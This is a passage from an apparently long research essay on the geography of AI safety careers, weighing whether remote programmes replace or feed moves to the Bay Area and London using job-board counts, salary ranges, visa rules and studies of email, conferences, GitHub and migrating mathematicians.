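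Suppose that online groups have led to 20 lasting AI safety organisations, 4 in the hubs and 16 dispersed. If someone looking for examples finds 80% of those in the hubs but only 20% of the dispersed ones, she will find about three of each (0.8 × 4 and 0.2 × 16 are both 3.2). She would conclude that half of these organisations end up in a hub, when the true share is a fifth. The percentages are invented, and the real bias could be smaller. But even a fairly long list of cases wouldn't remove it.

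A better method would be to start with everyone who was active in a group on a given date, whatever happened to them later. EleutherAI's server is public, so a researcher could list everyone who posted in its research channels in January 2021 and try to find out where they lived then, where they live now and what they work on. The main obstacle is that many of them posted under pseudonyms such as AI_WAIFU.

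## Where the jobs are and who can take them

In about March 2023, a LessWrong commenter counted the AI safety and policy jobs on 80,000 Hours' job board by city. Of the 112 jobs, 61 were in San Francisco, 16 were in London, and the other 35 were elsewhere or remote. The approximate date is based on another comment in the same discussion, posted on 24 March 2023.

Nobody seems to have published a similar count since. *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* (Zurek, 2026) analysed three years of AI safety postings from the same board, but by skill and type of employer. The adverts on *Jobs*, an AI safety job board, do name every city. The table below uses 47 AI jobs listed there between 20 February and 6 March 2026. It leaves out fellowships, courses, grants, jobs in other causes and a few doubtful cases, such as an export-control engineer at the US Bureau of Industry and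 Security. A job counts towards each hub its advert names, and towards the last row only if it is remote or in neither hub.

| Place named in the advert | March 2023 (112 jobs) | February–March 2026 (47 jobs) |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco Bay Area | 61 (54%) | 21 (45%) |
| London | 16 (14%) | 5 (11%) |
| Remote, or in neither hub | 35 (31%) | 23 (49%) |

The 2026 column adds up to 49 because one job, at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, appears in all three rows.

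The share of jobs that named at least one of the two hubs fell from 69% to 53%. This may not mean that jobs are dispersing, because the samples are small enough that the fall could be due to chance, and a single employer can shift a fortnight's figures. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, posted 7 of the 21 Bay Area jobs, mostly in communications. Five of the 25 jobs that named a hub also offered another location, so only 20 (43% of all jobs) were limited to the Bay Area or London.

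Sixteen jobs were neither remote nor in a hub. Four were in Washington, three at German universities and two in Montreal, and the rest were in Israel or elsewhere in Europe and the north-eastern United States. None was in Africa, Latin America, Australia or the rest of Asia. Someone in Manila or Nairobi would therefore have to emigrate for most jobs outside the hubs too.

### What Joel could apply for from Manila

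Seven of the 47 jobs were remote, but two were only for people in the United States. That left five (11%) that Joel, the invented programmer, could have done from home. Three were operations jobs, two at FAR.AI and one at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI. The other two were research jobs at Epoch AI and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. The only remote job with "alignment" in its title, at the software company AE Studio, was one of the two for people in the United States.

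Some technical jobs are open to people abroad. In June 2026 *Effective altruism jobs*, a list that covers several causes, included a remote research scientist post at Apart Research studying manipulation by AI systems, with a preference for candidates from Europe. But five remote jobs a fortnight would be only about 130 a year, and SPAR expected to accept more than 500 mentees in a single round. People in Berkeley who prefer to work from home can also apply for these jobs.

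Many vacancies also require experience. On 17 June 2026, AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026) found 69 open jobs at eight AI safety organisations. Only 6% were accessible to people early in their careers, which meant that the title had a word such as "junior" or the advert asked for two years' experience or less, while 46% had an explicitly senior title. 80,000 Hours' *Understanding trends in our AI job postings* found that jobs for people with one to nine years' experience dominated its board in 2023 and 2024. The two findings are compatible because that range includes jobs that ask for three or four years' experience, which excludes new graduates.

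Four of the five jobs Joel could have done from home were open to people with less than five years' experience, so he would probably have had enough experience for them. A student who had just finished SPAR in Nairobi would have had fewer options.

The skills programmes teach don't always match the vacancies either. Zurek found that 49% of postings at AI companies asked for information security and 37% for research. A security engineer in Manila might therefore improve his chances more by getting better at his current job than by taking on a part-time research project. Zurek also warns that employers fill many positions without advertising them. People who share an office with the employer are more likely to hear about these positions, so the adverts probably understate how much of the work goes to people in the hubs.

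### Where employers want people to live

Most of the adverts on the two boards fit into four groups. The table adds two vacancies from elsewhere, at 80,000 Hours and the Safe AI Forum, which organises international meetings on AI safety.

| Where the employee has to live | Examples from 2026 |
|---|---|
| Near a named office | Anthropic (usually San Francisco, often with New York, Washington or Seattle as alternatives); Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute (London); METR (Bay Area); Apollo Research (London or Washington, depending on the job) |
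| Near an office, or anywhere in the same country | Coefficient Giving (San Francisco); AE Studio (Los Angeles) |
| Anywhere, but preferably in certain places | 80,000 Hours (London, San Francisco or Washington); Safe AI Forum (the UK, the US East Coast or the Bay Area); Apart Research (Europe) |
| Anywhere | Epoch AI, FAR.AI, Kairos |

A job advertised in a particular city may not require five days a week in the office. In *Do any AI alignment orgs hire remotely?*, an older LessWrong thread, somebody reported that Anthropic wanted people in its Californian office at least part of the time. A rule like that helps an engineer in Sacramento, who can take the train twice a week, but Joel would have to emigrate for a hybrid job in San Francisco, just as he would for a full-time office job.

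Fellowships follow a similar pattern, with MATS and Astra both in person by default. The employers that hire from anywhere are mostly small nonprofits, while the companies that train the most advanced models want people near an office. Those companies now have more offices, though. By June 2026 Anthropic was also advertising for a security engineer in Zürich and economists in London and Singapore, and Jobs Radar, a site that reposts vacancies, listed an alignment research job that mentioned a London team. The Singapore job, however, would not suit an alignment researcher who wants to live there.

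### What the same job pays in different places

Kairos advertises its jobs as remote, but says it has "a center of gravity in the Bay Area". Senior staff get a base salary of $140,000 to $195,000, or up to $270,000 if they live in the Bay Area. Generalists get $105,000 to $145,000, or up to $200,000 in the Bay Area. Kairos also pays more than the base in London, Washington, Boston and New York.

At the top of both ranges, Bay Area pay is about 38% higher, which gives a senior employee an extra $75,000 a year. If tax took 40% of it, she would keep $45,000, or $3,750 a month, for the higher cost of living. Housing could easily use up most of that. When MIRI was looking for a new location in 2021, houses near Bellingham cost about 40% as much per square foot as in Berkeley. If rents differed as much, a flat that costs $1,500 a month in Bellingham would cost $3,750 in Berkeley, and she would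 have $1,500 a month left. A family home at $3,000 would cost $7,500, leaving her $750 a month worse off before childcare. Rents probably differ less than house prices do, so this exaggerates the problem somewhat. Still, the Bay Area supplement suits a single person much better than a family.

80,000 Hours goes further and also pays people in the United States more than people elsewhere. Its summer 2026 advert on the careers site Escape the City, for someone to improve its content, gives these ranges:

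| Location | Salary |
|---|---|
| San Francisco | $126,000–163,000 |
| Washington | $111,000–144,000 |
| Remote in the United States | $97,000–125,000 |
| Remote elsewhere | $88,000–114,000 |
| London | £78,000–101,000 |

Someone who did this job from Manila would earn 70% of the San Francisco salary. At about the same time, 80,000 Hours advertised a headhunting job that would pay remote staff outside the United States about 86% of the London salary. Either salary would buy a lot in Manila, so anyone there who gets such a job has little financial reason to leave.

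These salaries come from nonprofits that support the field. The AI companies probably pay their researchers much more, and their jobs are the least likely to be remote. For a technical researcher, the realistic alternative to a job in San Francisco may be a grant rather than 70% of the same salary. *Jobs* listed several grants open to people anywhere in the world. But as a commenter on *Remote AI Alignment Overhang?* points out, most people find it much harder to work independently than in a team.

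### Getting into the United States

Fellows and employees need different immigration permission. MATS accepts all nationalities, and about half of its fellows are international, but it can't guarantee that a consulate will give them a visa. Citizens of about forty countries, most of them rich, can visit the United States without a visa for up to 90 days, just long enough for a twelve-week programme. Filipinos and Kenyans have to apply for a visa first and usually attend an interview. Visitors can't take an ordinary job, and whether they can accept a stipend depends on how the programme arranges it. The J-1 exchange visa allows longer stays for research or training, but only through a government-approved sponsor.

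Foreign students at American universities may also be able to do an internship on their F-1 visa if it counts towards their degree, such as a summer at a safety organisation. In August 2026 the government tried to restrict this to training that every student on the degree has to do. A judge suspended the restriction on 17 November while the case continues, according to Jackson Lewis' *F-1 Student Visa Rules* (2026). The day before, another judge had set aside a rule that would have replaced open-ended stays for F-1 students and J-1 visitors with a limit of about four years, according to National Law Review's *Court Vacates DHS Rule Setting Fixed Admission Periods*.

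The usual visa for a permanent job is the H-1B. An employer has to sponsor the worker, who needs specialised knowledge and at least a bachelor's degree. The visa lasts three years and can be extended for three more, and Congress limits the basic number to 65,000 a year (JURIST, *US appeals court continues ban on $100K fee for H-1B visas*, 2026). More people apply than there are visas, so the government holds a lottery.

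Filing used to cost an employer $2,000 to $5,000, depending on its size. In September 2025 President Trump added a $100,000 fee. According to the American Institute of Physics guide *Visa and immigration policy*, a federal court in Washington upheld the fee that December, but one in Massachusetts struck it down in June 2026, calling it an unlawful tax. Trump extended the fee for another year on 18 September, and a judge in California blocked the extension on 30 September.

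At the end of November 2026, employers therefore didn't have to pay the fee. The immigration service had begun to approve petitions without it, although some were late. But the government has appealed against both rulings, and Business Today's *H 1B $100,000 fee update US approves petitions without payment* reports that the service will collect the fee if the courts lift their orders. The administration has also proposed a separate fee of $103,265, which could apply from March 2027.

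The original fee was particularly bad for people who had trained remotely, because it covered only new petitions for workers outside the country. An employer would have had to pay $100,000 to hire a Filipino straight from a SPAR project in Manila, but would not have owed the fee for an equally able Filipino studying at Berkeley. The proposed fee would cover every petition that counts towards the annual limit, so it would affect the student too. Universities and some nonprofit research organisations are outside that limit, so they would not have to pay the fee.

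A six-figure fee is also a much greater burden for a small nonprofit than for Anthropic, since it is roughly a year's base salary for a generalist at Kairos. *California schools back off from hiring foreign teachers over visa fee uncertainty* (Davies and Mochernak, 2026) suggests that even a blocked fee can deter employers. Long Beach's school district won't recruit abroad while the fee's future is uncertain, because it couldn't afford to pay. A safety nonprofit with twelve staff may well decide the same, though it can probably raise extra money more easily than a school district.

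The lottery also causes delays, because registration is in March and the jobs normally start in October. A mentee who finished SPAR in May 2026 and then found a Californian employer would have to wait until October 2027 to start, even if she won the lottery. Kairos expects its most promising participants to start useful work within five to nine months, which is far sooner. The O-1 visa has no lottery or annual limit, but it requires evidence of extraordinary ability, such as major awards or influential publications, which a three-month project and some good forum posts would rarely provide.

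### Getting into the United Kingdom

London is usually simpler for an employee. The Skilled Worker visa requires a job offer from a licensed employer and a minimum salary, and 80,000 Hours' London pay is probably well above that minimum. The visa has no lottery, so employers can hire at any time of year. Established or very promising researchers can apply for a Global Talent visa without a job offer, though they normally need an endorsement from a body such as the Royal Society. The High Potential Individual visa doesn't require a job offer either, but is only for recent graduates of certain highly ranked universities outside the UK.

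Fellows can have an easier time too, since foreigners in the 2024 MATS extension could stay longer in London than in the United States.

The cost of the visa can still be a problem. Besides the application fee, most people pay a health charge in advance for each year of the visa, and another for each family member they bring. Some employers cover these costs, but someone without savings would need to ask whether theirs does before accepting the job.

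Joel therefore probably has a better chance of being allowed to work in London, but the Bay Area had four times as many jobs in the 2026 count. Some people who train remotely and then move to London may have wanted to go to Berkeley.

### People the rules exclude

The degree requirement affects some of the people online communities are best at discovering. A self-taught programmer can build a reputation on a Discord server without anyone asking what he studied. He can't get an H-1B on reputation alone, although years of skilled work can sometimes count in place of a degree. Kairos has noticed more people dropping out of university to work on AI safety. An American who drops out can partly undo the decision by going back, but a foreign student in California also loses the visa that lets her stay, and may not qualify for a work visa.

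Families have to pay for a larger flat, and visa rules may also keep one partner from working. The husband or wife of an H-1B holder generally can't work in the United States until an application for permanent residence is well advanced. In Britain, a skilled worker's partner who comes on a dependant's visa can usually take a job. A couple who both have careers might therefore choose an offer in London over a better-paid one in San Francisco.

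Short contracts make moving riskier for people who depend on a work visa. An H-1B holder who loses a job generally has up to 60 days to find another sponsor or leave the United States. Someone with a year's savings and no children may be more willing to accept that risk than someone with children at school. Residential programmes that pay for housing and travel help with the first few months, but not if a grant runs out two years later.

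Even remote employees can need visas. Someone who worked for Kairos from Nairobi would need one to attend a staff retreat in California. 80,000 Hours wants remote staff to overlap with the British or American working day for a few hours. Someone in Manila could manage this with colleagues in London, who start work in the late afternoon Philippine time, but colleagues in California start around midnight.

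### Staying by choice

Some people could move but would rather not. One participant in the 2023 discussion about jobs was looking for alignment work and had found that most of it would require relocating, which he wasn't keen to do. A good remote job is most likely to replace a move for people like him, who might otherwise have relocated.

If someone in Nairobi can't get a visa and would have stayed there with or without SPAR, she isn't evidence that SPAR substitutes for moving to a hub. SPAR may still determine whether she works on AI safety at all. The same is true of a man in Warsaw who is legally free to leave but stays to look after his mother. *There should be more AI safety hubs*, a LessWrong post in favour of offices in more cities, calls such people "geographically immobile".

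Both groups look the same in a list of alumni who work from home. A survey could separate them by asking whether they would move if an employer in a hub offered its usual salary and arranged the visa. Those who say no are probably staying by choice, but the man in Warsaw would also say no, so the survey would have to ask why. Some people may also have persuaded themselves that they never wanted to go, because that is easier to accept than being refused.

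Researchers could use the H-1B fee to test whether alumni who stayed in their home countries wanted to leave, without relying on what they say. The fee applied to workers abroad from September 2025, and the courts have since blocked it. If programmes recorded where their alumni lived, a researcher could compare Filipinos and Indians who finished SPAR in their home countries with those who finished it at American universities. Suppose fewer of the first group moved to the Bay Area while the fee was in force, the number recovered afterwards, and the second group's moves hardly changed. That would suggest that many of those who stayed in their home countries had been waiting for a chance to leave.

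## What studies of other fields show

Nobody seems to have run a controlled study of whether taking part online makes people in AI safety more or less likely to move. Economists have studied similar questions in other fields, including what happened when American universities first got email, when a hurricane stopped political scientists from meeting, and when mathematics prodigies emigrated.

This research contains three distinct claims: that online contact widens collaboration, that meetings start collaborations, and that people who move produce more. Wider collaboration online favours the substitution hypothesis, because it means people can do more from where they already live. Higher output among movers would give people a reason to use an online programme as a feeder, but it doesn't show that they do. The claim about meetings could favour either hypothesis, since people can meet future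 collaborators on a week's visit or by living in the same city.

### Email between universities

BITNET was an early computer network that gave universities email, mailing lists and a way to send each other data. Three had joined by the end of 1981 and 225 by 1990. Because they joined in different years, Agrawal and Goldfarb (2006), in *Restructuring Research*, could estimate what the network did for collaboration. They took 16,495 papers from seven leading electrical engineering journals, published between 1981 and 1991. For every possible pair among 270 American universities, they checked whether the two had published together in each year. Their estimate is essentially

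effect = (change among pairs once both had joined) − (change over the same years among other pairs)

so anything that made engineers everywhere collaborate more cancels out.

Collaboration between two universities rose by about 40% once both had joined BITNET. It didn't rise when only one had joined. It also didn't rise in the years just before they joined, as it probably would have if universities had signed up because they were already working together more. Agrawal and Goldfarb still prefer to say that BITNET "facilitated" collaboration, because universities didn't join at random.

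Middle-ranking universities benefited most. Agrawal and Goldfarb divided the 270 universities into thirds by their earlier research funding, and found that collaboration between the top and middle thirds rose by 133%. It didn't rise between top universities, or in pairs that included a university from the bottom third. A possible reason is that engineers at rich universities won the grants and ran the expensive equipment, then sent the data to colleagues elsewhere for analysis. If so, more researchers took part, but they didn't necessarily all help choose the research questions.

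Distance still mattered a great deal. The table gives the increase for pairs of one top and one middle-ranking university.

| Distance between the two universities | Additional pairs publishing together each year, per 10,000 pairs |
|---|---|
| Under 100 km | 142 |
| 100–500 km | 22 |
| 500–1,000 km | 14 |
| 1,000–3,000 km | 12 |
| Over 3,000 km | 23 |

Email helped neighbours such as MIT and Northeastern most, although they could already meet easily. This fits Gaspar and Glaeser's theory that calls and meetings can reinforce each other. Distant pairs also gained, including those on opposite coasts. The difference is probably smaller in proportional terms than the table suggests, because neighbours already worked together more. Over the whole period, universities twice as far apart wrote about 28% fewer joint papers. Agrawal and Goldfarb repeated the findings about rank and distance in the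 version they published in 2008.

The long-distance collaborators were rarely strangers. Agrawal and Goldfarb looked up the collaborators' biographies for 163 of the collaborations. Where the universities were more than 100 km apart, 83% of the collaborations involved people who had once been at the same institution, usually as professor and student, compared with 44% for closer universities. The sample covers long-distance collaboration in general, not just the collaborations that email added, but it suggests that the network mostly helped people continue relationships they had begun in person. A MATS fellow who goes home and keeps working with her mentor fits this pattern better than a newcomer on a Discord server does.

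There is also some evidence of new partnerships. Wernsdorf, Nagler and Watzinger (2022), in *ICT, Collaboration, and Innovation*, found that inventors connected to universities patented substantially more after BITNET arrived, mainly in teams that hadn't worked together before. However, the members of these teams may already have known each other.

These results support substitution for people who already have a research job. The engineers at middle-ranking universities kept their salaries and laboratories and gained better-placed colleagues. Joel could gain similar colleagues through SPAR, but he would still have to spend his workday writing backend software. The study also didn't follow individual engineers, so BITNET may have been a feeder for some of them, who used their new contacts to get jobs at top universities.

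### Ninety minutes in the same room

In early 2012, Boudreau, Brady and colleagues ran an experiment with medical researchers at Harvard. *A Field Experiment on Search Costs and the Formation of Scientific Collaborations* reports that spending part of an evening in the same room seemed to affect whether the researchers collaborated, even though they worked in the same area and could already find each other's publications and contact details on a public website.

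Anyone who wanted to apply for one of fifteen $50,000 grants for medical imaging had to attend one of three evening events. The organisers randomly assigned the 402 participants to rooms of roughly 30 to 40 people. For 45 minutes, half the people in each room stood beside posters about their ideas while the others walked round and talked to them, and then they swapped. Afterwards everyone received a booklet with the posters and contact details from every room. The groups therefore had the same written information and differed only in whom they had spent the session with.

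Nineteen of the 6,702 pairs who had shared a room (0.28%) applied for a grant together, compared with 33 of the 19,962 pairs who came on the same evening but were in different rooms (0.16%). Sharing a room raised the chance by about 75%. But about 11 of the 19 pairs would have been expected to apply together without sharing a room, so the estimate depends on roughly eight additional pairs, and it is statistically significant at the usual 5% level in only some versions of the analysis.

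The effect was concentrated among people with similar interests. Eleven of the 19 pairs from the same room worked in the same clinical area, compared with 9 of the 33 from different rooms. Even colleagues who shared a subject had apparently overlooked each other until they met, despite the website.

If the effect were the same in AI safety, it would be small for any single event. A workshop for 30 people contains 435 possible pairs, so an increase of 0.12 percentage points would add about one collaboration for every two workshops. A week together should lead to more collaborations than the 90 minutes Harvard's researchers had. But those researchers had an unusually good reason to team up, because every application needed at least two people and the deadline was only weeks away.

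Two people who had already published together were about 12 percentage points more likely to apply together, roughly a hundred times the effect of sharing a room at the meeting. The comparison is rough, because there were only 40 such pairs and they were not randomly assigned. Still, it suggests that once someone has found a good collaborator, keeping in touch, which a chat server can help with, may be more useful than meeting new people.

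For AI safety, the experiment is better evidence about visits than about moving, because everyone in it already worked at Harvard or its hospitals, and a visitor could easily attend a 90-minute meeting. It also compared a meeting to a booklet and a website, and did not test video calls, which might have worked just as well. SPAR could test them by randomly assigning mentees to small video rooms at its Demo Day and counting the projects they later start together. Putting 500 mentees in rooms of 33 would create about 8,000 pairs who had shared a room, slightly more than at Harvard.

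### The conference that didn't happen

People who attend the same conference often write papers together later, but they might have done so anyway, because they work on similar subjects. The American Political Science Association cancelled its 2012 annual meeting because of Hurricane Isaac, a reason unrelated to who would have collaborated anyway. *Lost in the Storm* (Campos, Lopez de Leon and McQuillin, 2018) uses the cancellation to estimate how many collaborations the meeting would have started.

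According to Times Higher Education's *Lost in the storm*, researchers calculated that the academics who were due to attend the conference should later have produced 624 joint papers. They produced 548, which is 76 papers, or 12%, fewer. *Lost in the Storm*, The Iceberg's summary of the research, reports that attending a large conference makes someone about one-sixth more likely to write a paper with at least one of the other participants. The collaborations that conferences start also lead to papers in higher-ranked journals, which suggests that they are better matched.

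Lopez de Leon and McQuillin (2018) used the same cancellation and 29,142 articles, and concluded that conferences increase the academic impact of individual papers. A researcher who stays at home may therefore lose readers as well as co-authors.

Academics at distant institutions who worked on closely related subjects lost the most. A likely reason is that colleagues in the same city could meet the following week anyway. This implies that conferences are especially useful to people who live far apart, and that a dispersed field could recover some of the benefits of a hub by meeting regularly. The finding supports the view that remote participation can substitute for living in a hub, if it includes travel.

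The political scientists could all email each other in 2012, but they still didn't write those 76 papers. Even without the meeting, though, they wrote 88% of the expected number, and they missed only one of the many conferences they could attend in a career. Someone in Nairobi whose visa applications keep failing might miss all of them. The study can't show how much she would lose, since missing ten conferences may not have ten times the effect of missing one.

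### Public code and the job market

Open-source software is probably the closest parallel to AI safety's online communities. Strangers improve each other's code in public, usually without meeting, and employers can inspect their work. Most of this happens on GitHub, a website where developers store code and record every change.

Wachs, Nitecki and colleagues (2021), in *The geography of Open Source Software*, located more than half a million active GitHub contributors in early 2021. Compared with 2010, more of them were in Asia, Latin America and Eastern Europe. Within countries, however, they were even more concentrated in certain regions than high-tech jobs were, although software is probably among the easiest kinds of work to do from anywhere.

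By analogy, AI safety could recruit from many more countries and still find most of its new members in a few large cities, such as Bangalore or São Paulo. Economic and social conditions explained at most half of the differences between European regions, so a few energetic organisers may also affect where a local group forms.

The study is a snapshot, so it can't show whether developers moved to these regions or grew up there. According to Wachs (2021), in *The Geography of OSS*, the locations came mainly from users' GitHub and Twitter profiles, with email addresses as a further clue. Some may be out of date, because people forget to update their profiles when they move. The study covers only developers who had made at least 100 changes to code over two years, which leaves out most beginners.

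In *Career Concerns As Public Good*, the economists Abou El-Komboz and Goldbeck (2024) followed about 22,900 developers and found that those who relocated for a job were unusually active on GitHub while they were looking for one. The increase was about 16% in an earlier version of the paper. The extra work went mostly into visible projects and programming languages that employers value, which strongly suggests that developers expect public work to help them get hired.

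The study doesn't show how often public work leads to a move, because all the developers in it had moved. The same problem affects accounts from people in Berkeley who remember posting on LessWrong before they were hired.

A change to GitHub is better evidence that a public record helps. In 2016 GitHub began letting users display their contributions more accurately on their profiles. Gupta, Nishesh and Simintzi (2024) found that moves to large firms then rose by 5.7% among employees with markedly more contributions than average (one standard deviation more). Their skills hadn't suddenly improved, so greater visibility is the most likely explanation. Many moved into senior posts, and small firms that lost productive staff grew more slowly.

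That effect is modest. If 100 of 1,000 employees would have moved to a large firm anyway, a 5.7% increase would add about six. The effect may be larger for people who have no well-known employer on their CV. OpenUK, an industry body, interviewed one developer who credits his GitHub profile with getting him a job without a technical interview. But Gupta and colleagues studied people who were already employed, and many SPAR mentees are not.

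A developer in London could also join a large firm without moving to another city. Together, the GitHub studies are good evidence that public work helps some people get jobs, but not that it leads them to relocate.

### Remote teams and new ideas

In *Remote collaboration fuses fewer breakthrough ideas*, Lin, Frey and Wu (2023) analysed 20 million research articles and 4 million patent applications. They found that remote teams were less likely to make breakthroughs than teams who worked in the same place, which casts doubt on whether people can do comparable work from home.

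They judged breakthroughs by how disruptive a paper or patent was. The usual index of disruption compares three groups of later papers:

D = (a − b) / (a + b + c)

Here a is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, b is the number that cite both, and c is the number that cite only its references. A paper scores close to 1 if it makes its predecessors seem obsolete, and below zero if people cite it alongside them.

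The index is sensitive to things that have little to do with new ideas. Suppose a = 60, b = 20 and c = 120, so D = 40/200 = 0.2. If the same research were published with ten more standard works in its reference list, and 20 of the 60 later papers also cited one of these works, a and b would both be 40 and D would fall to zero. Remote teams may well cite more literature because their members come from different departments, so a fair comparison has to allow for the length of reference lists. Missing data can inflate D. If a database contains none of a paper's references, b and c are zero, and a single later citation gives the paper the maximum score of 1.

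Disruption is also an odd standard for much of AI safety. A careful replication, or a more reliable version of an existing evaluation, might be a team's most useful work that year, but it would probably score badly because people would cite it together with the original.

The teams also weren't assigned at random. A group in Berkeley that needs help with one well-defined statistical problem may ask a specialist in Warsaw, while two people with a vague new idea may prefer to work on it with somebody down the corridor. In that case, remote projects would be less disruptive on average even if distance did no harm. Having 20 million papers in the dataset doesn't remove this bias.

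Wright reports in *Physics Magazine* that scientists who collaborate online mostly contribute to technical advances rather than disruptive ones. This fits the division of labour that BITNET may have encouraged. Remote contractors in AI safety might be left with the same kind of work.

Wu told Wright that young researchers need to be able to move between countries and meet regularly in person. Regular meetings may well help, but the study compared teams and didn't follow individuals who moved, so it can't separate the benefit of emigrating from that of spending a month together while a project takes shape.

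### Mathematicians who moved

Migrants are often more ambitious or able than the people they leave behind, so moving may explain little of their later success. The International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for teenagers, helps researchers account for this difference because it measures people's ability before most of them leave home. Agarwal, Ganguli and colleagues (2021) traced the later careers of medallists and surveyed participants about where they had wanted to study, in *Why U.S. Immigration Barriers Matter for the Global Advancement of Science*.

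Agarwal and colleagues found that migrants to the United States were up to six times as productive as migrants to other countries, even after allowing for how talented they had been as teenagers. The sample included more than 2,200 medallists from over 100 countries, according to *Skilled Migrants to the U.S. Are Up To Six Times More Productive* (2021), a summary by the American think tank ITIF. However, the summary's headline compares the migrants with people who stayed at home, while the economists' own abstract compares them with migrants to other countries.

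The result therefore suggests that moving abroad may be worth much less to a mathematician than moving to a leading centre. If the same is true of AI safety, a Filipino who emigrates to a city with few AI safety employers may gain much less than one who moves to London. "Up to" also means that six is the largest of the estimates.

A different comparison is more relevant to people who start far from the centres. The economists reported in an IMF article (2021) that participants from low-income countries publish 34% fewer mathematics papers than equally talented participants from high-income countries, and receive 56% fewer citations. But this comparison groups people by where they were born, and some later moved. The gap could come from fewer chances to emigrate, poorer universities at home, or families who needed someone to earn a good salary straight away.

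An olympiad score also leaves out some things that affect a career. Two 18-year-olds with the same medal may differ in their English, their savings and how much they want to be mathematicians, and American universities may consider all of this when choosing between them. Someone who leaves mathematics for a well-paid job in finance publishes nothing, which lowers the group's average but doesn't show that she was a less capable researcher.

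Evidence from GitHub relies less on comparing different people. In *Productivity Spillovers among Knowledge Workers in Agglomerations*, Abou El-Komboz, Fackler and Goldbeck tracked individual developers from 2015 to 2021 and found that they became more productive when more developers were around them. The effect seems much smaller than the difference between groups of olympiad medallists, perhaps because most developers in a cluster aren't at the equivalent of a leading mathematics department. Both findings suggest that some of a hub's advantage is real.

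A larger gain from moving increases D in Joel's decision about the London job, which gives him a stronger reason to use a remote programme as a feeder. Like an online programme, the olympiad lets people on another continent see how good a teenager is.

Showing ability was often not enough to get participants to the country where they wanted to study. In a research brief, Agarwal and colleagues report that 66% of participants from developing countries wanted to study in the United States but only 25% did, so fewer than four in ten of those who wanted to go went. They estimate that removing financial barriers could raise the scientific output of future participants by 42%. A remote AI safety programme might likewise identify many able people who would benefit from being in a hub but need money or a visa more than another course.

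### A small, young field with few donors

Only a few thousand people may be working on AI safety, whereas Harvard's medical school and its affiliated hospitals employ more than 11,000 faculty. A newcomer who reads the main forums for a year can learn who works on what, so finding potential collaborators is probably easier than it was for Harvard's researchers. But those people won't have heard of her, so meetings may help newcomers more than established researchers, who can rely on their reputations.

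In such a small field, one employer can also matter more than a general trend. BITNET's effect is an average over thousands of pairs of universities, none of which could change the geography of American engineering alone. If Anthropic hired a hundred alignment researchers in Singapore, the geography of AI safety could change within a year or two.

Long-distance collaboration in AI safety is harder for now because the field is young. By the 1980s, American engineering had professors all over the country who had once taught or studied under one another, and BITNET let them work together again. Few people in Nairobi or Manila have such ties to AI safety researchers elsewhere. Resident programmes are starting to create these ties, as people spend three months in Berkeley or London and return home with a mentor who knows their work. If AI safety follows the same pattern as engineering, working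 outside the hubs should become easier as more people form these ties, but mostly for those who have spent time in a hub first.

The small number of donors in AI safety could draw people to the hubs or make it easier to work elsewhere. Harvard's reviewers first judged the applications without knowing who had written them, so a chat at the event couldn't influence them directly. In AI safety, a reference from someone the funder trusts can make a large difference, and such people are easier to meet in Berkeley. But a few donors could also decide to pay good researchers wherever they live, whereas a university-based field would need hundreds of institutions to make the same choice.

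## Effects on geographic diversity and on the places people leave

An online programme can recruit from many more places and still send most of its successful participants to the same two hubs. The table gives an invented example of one year's newcomers to AI safety. Without an online route, 40 people enter from near the hubs and 10 from elsewhere, and all 50 end up living in a hub. The online route adds 40 people, all from elsewhere.

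| | Newcomers | From elsewhere | Living in the hubs | Living elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No online route | 50 | 10 (20%) | 50 | 0 |
| Online route, 40 of the 50 from elsewhere move | 90 | 50 (56%) | 80 | 10 (11%) |
| Online route, 25 move | 90 | 50 (56%) | 65 | 25 (28%) |
| Online route, 10 move | 90 | 50 (56%) | 50 | 40 (44%) |

Diversity of origin is the same in every row with an online route, because it doesn't depend on where people go afterwards. Diversity of location, however, depends almost entirely on how many people move. If 40 move, the hubs gain 30 more newcomers than they would have had, and everywhere else gains 10.

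The example assumes there is a job for everyone. If the hubs had only 50 places, and the 40 locals and 40 movers competed for them on equal terms, 25 of each would get in. With the 10 who work from home, that makes 60 newcomers, of whom 35 (58%) come from elsewhere, including 10 (17%) who still live there. Diversity of origin would have risen partly because 15 locals had lost their places.

A share "from elsewhere" also treats fifty people from Bangalore the same as one person from each of fifty cities. Ecologists and economists often use an effective number of places instead:

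effective number = 1 / (p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + …)

Each p is the share of people from one place. The effective number is 10 when ten places are equally common and close to 1 when one place dominates. Suppose 40 locals come equally from the Bay Area and London. If the other 50 people all come from Bangalore, the effective number of origins is 2.5. If ten come from each of five cities instead, it is 6.2, although newcomers make up 56% of the group in both cases. If 40 of the newcomers from the five cities then move, 20 to each hub, and two stay in each city, the effective number of places where people live is only 2.5.

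Some of those who stay at first will leave later. If a fifth of the people still living outside the hubs moved to one each year, about 34 of the 450 people from five yearly intakes of 90 would remain outside, or 7% rather than 11%. People who went home after a few years in London would raise that share.

### Where researchers publish

Published papers usually name the authors' employers, so they are evidence of where people work but not where they come from. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University, counts AI safety articles by country. ETO's *AI safety* gives these figures for 2019 to 2024. The most-cited articles are roughly the top tenth from each year.

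| Country | Share of articles | Share of most-cited articles | Growth in yearly output |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 21% | 30% | 66% |
| China | 12% | 16% | 365% |
| Germany | 5% | 5% | 139% |
| United Kingdom | 4% | 6% | 119% |
| India | 4% | 2% | 1,481% |

Researchers in Britain published slightly fewer articles than researchers in Germany, even though London is one of the two hubs. Carnegie Mellon in Pittsburgh published the most of any organisation, followed by Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Stanford and Berkeley came fifth and sixth, and none of the top ten was British.

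ETO's data or methods must have changed between its two releases, so the fall in the American share from one to the other is weak evidence that the field dispersed quickly. *Still a drop in the bucket*, the earlier release, put the share at 30% for 2018 to 2023, against 21% in the newer figures. But 30% of the roughly 45,000 articles in the earlier release is about 13,500, and the newer one has only 11,829 American articles for a later period in which output was growing. The growth rates are safer evidence because they come from a single release. American output grew more slowly than that of any other country in ETO's top ten, so the field did spread out somewhat.

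ETO defines AI safety very broadly, so its count probably includes many people who have never heard of MATS or LessWrong. The count omits articles published only in Chinese and research that companies keep private. It is also by country, so it doesn't distinguish Berkeley from Pittsburgh, and a Filipino who has moved to Stanford counts towards the US total.

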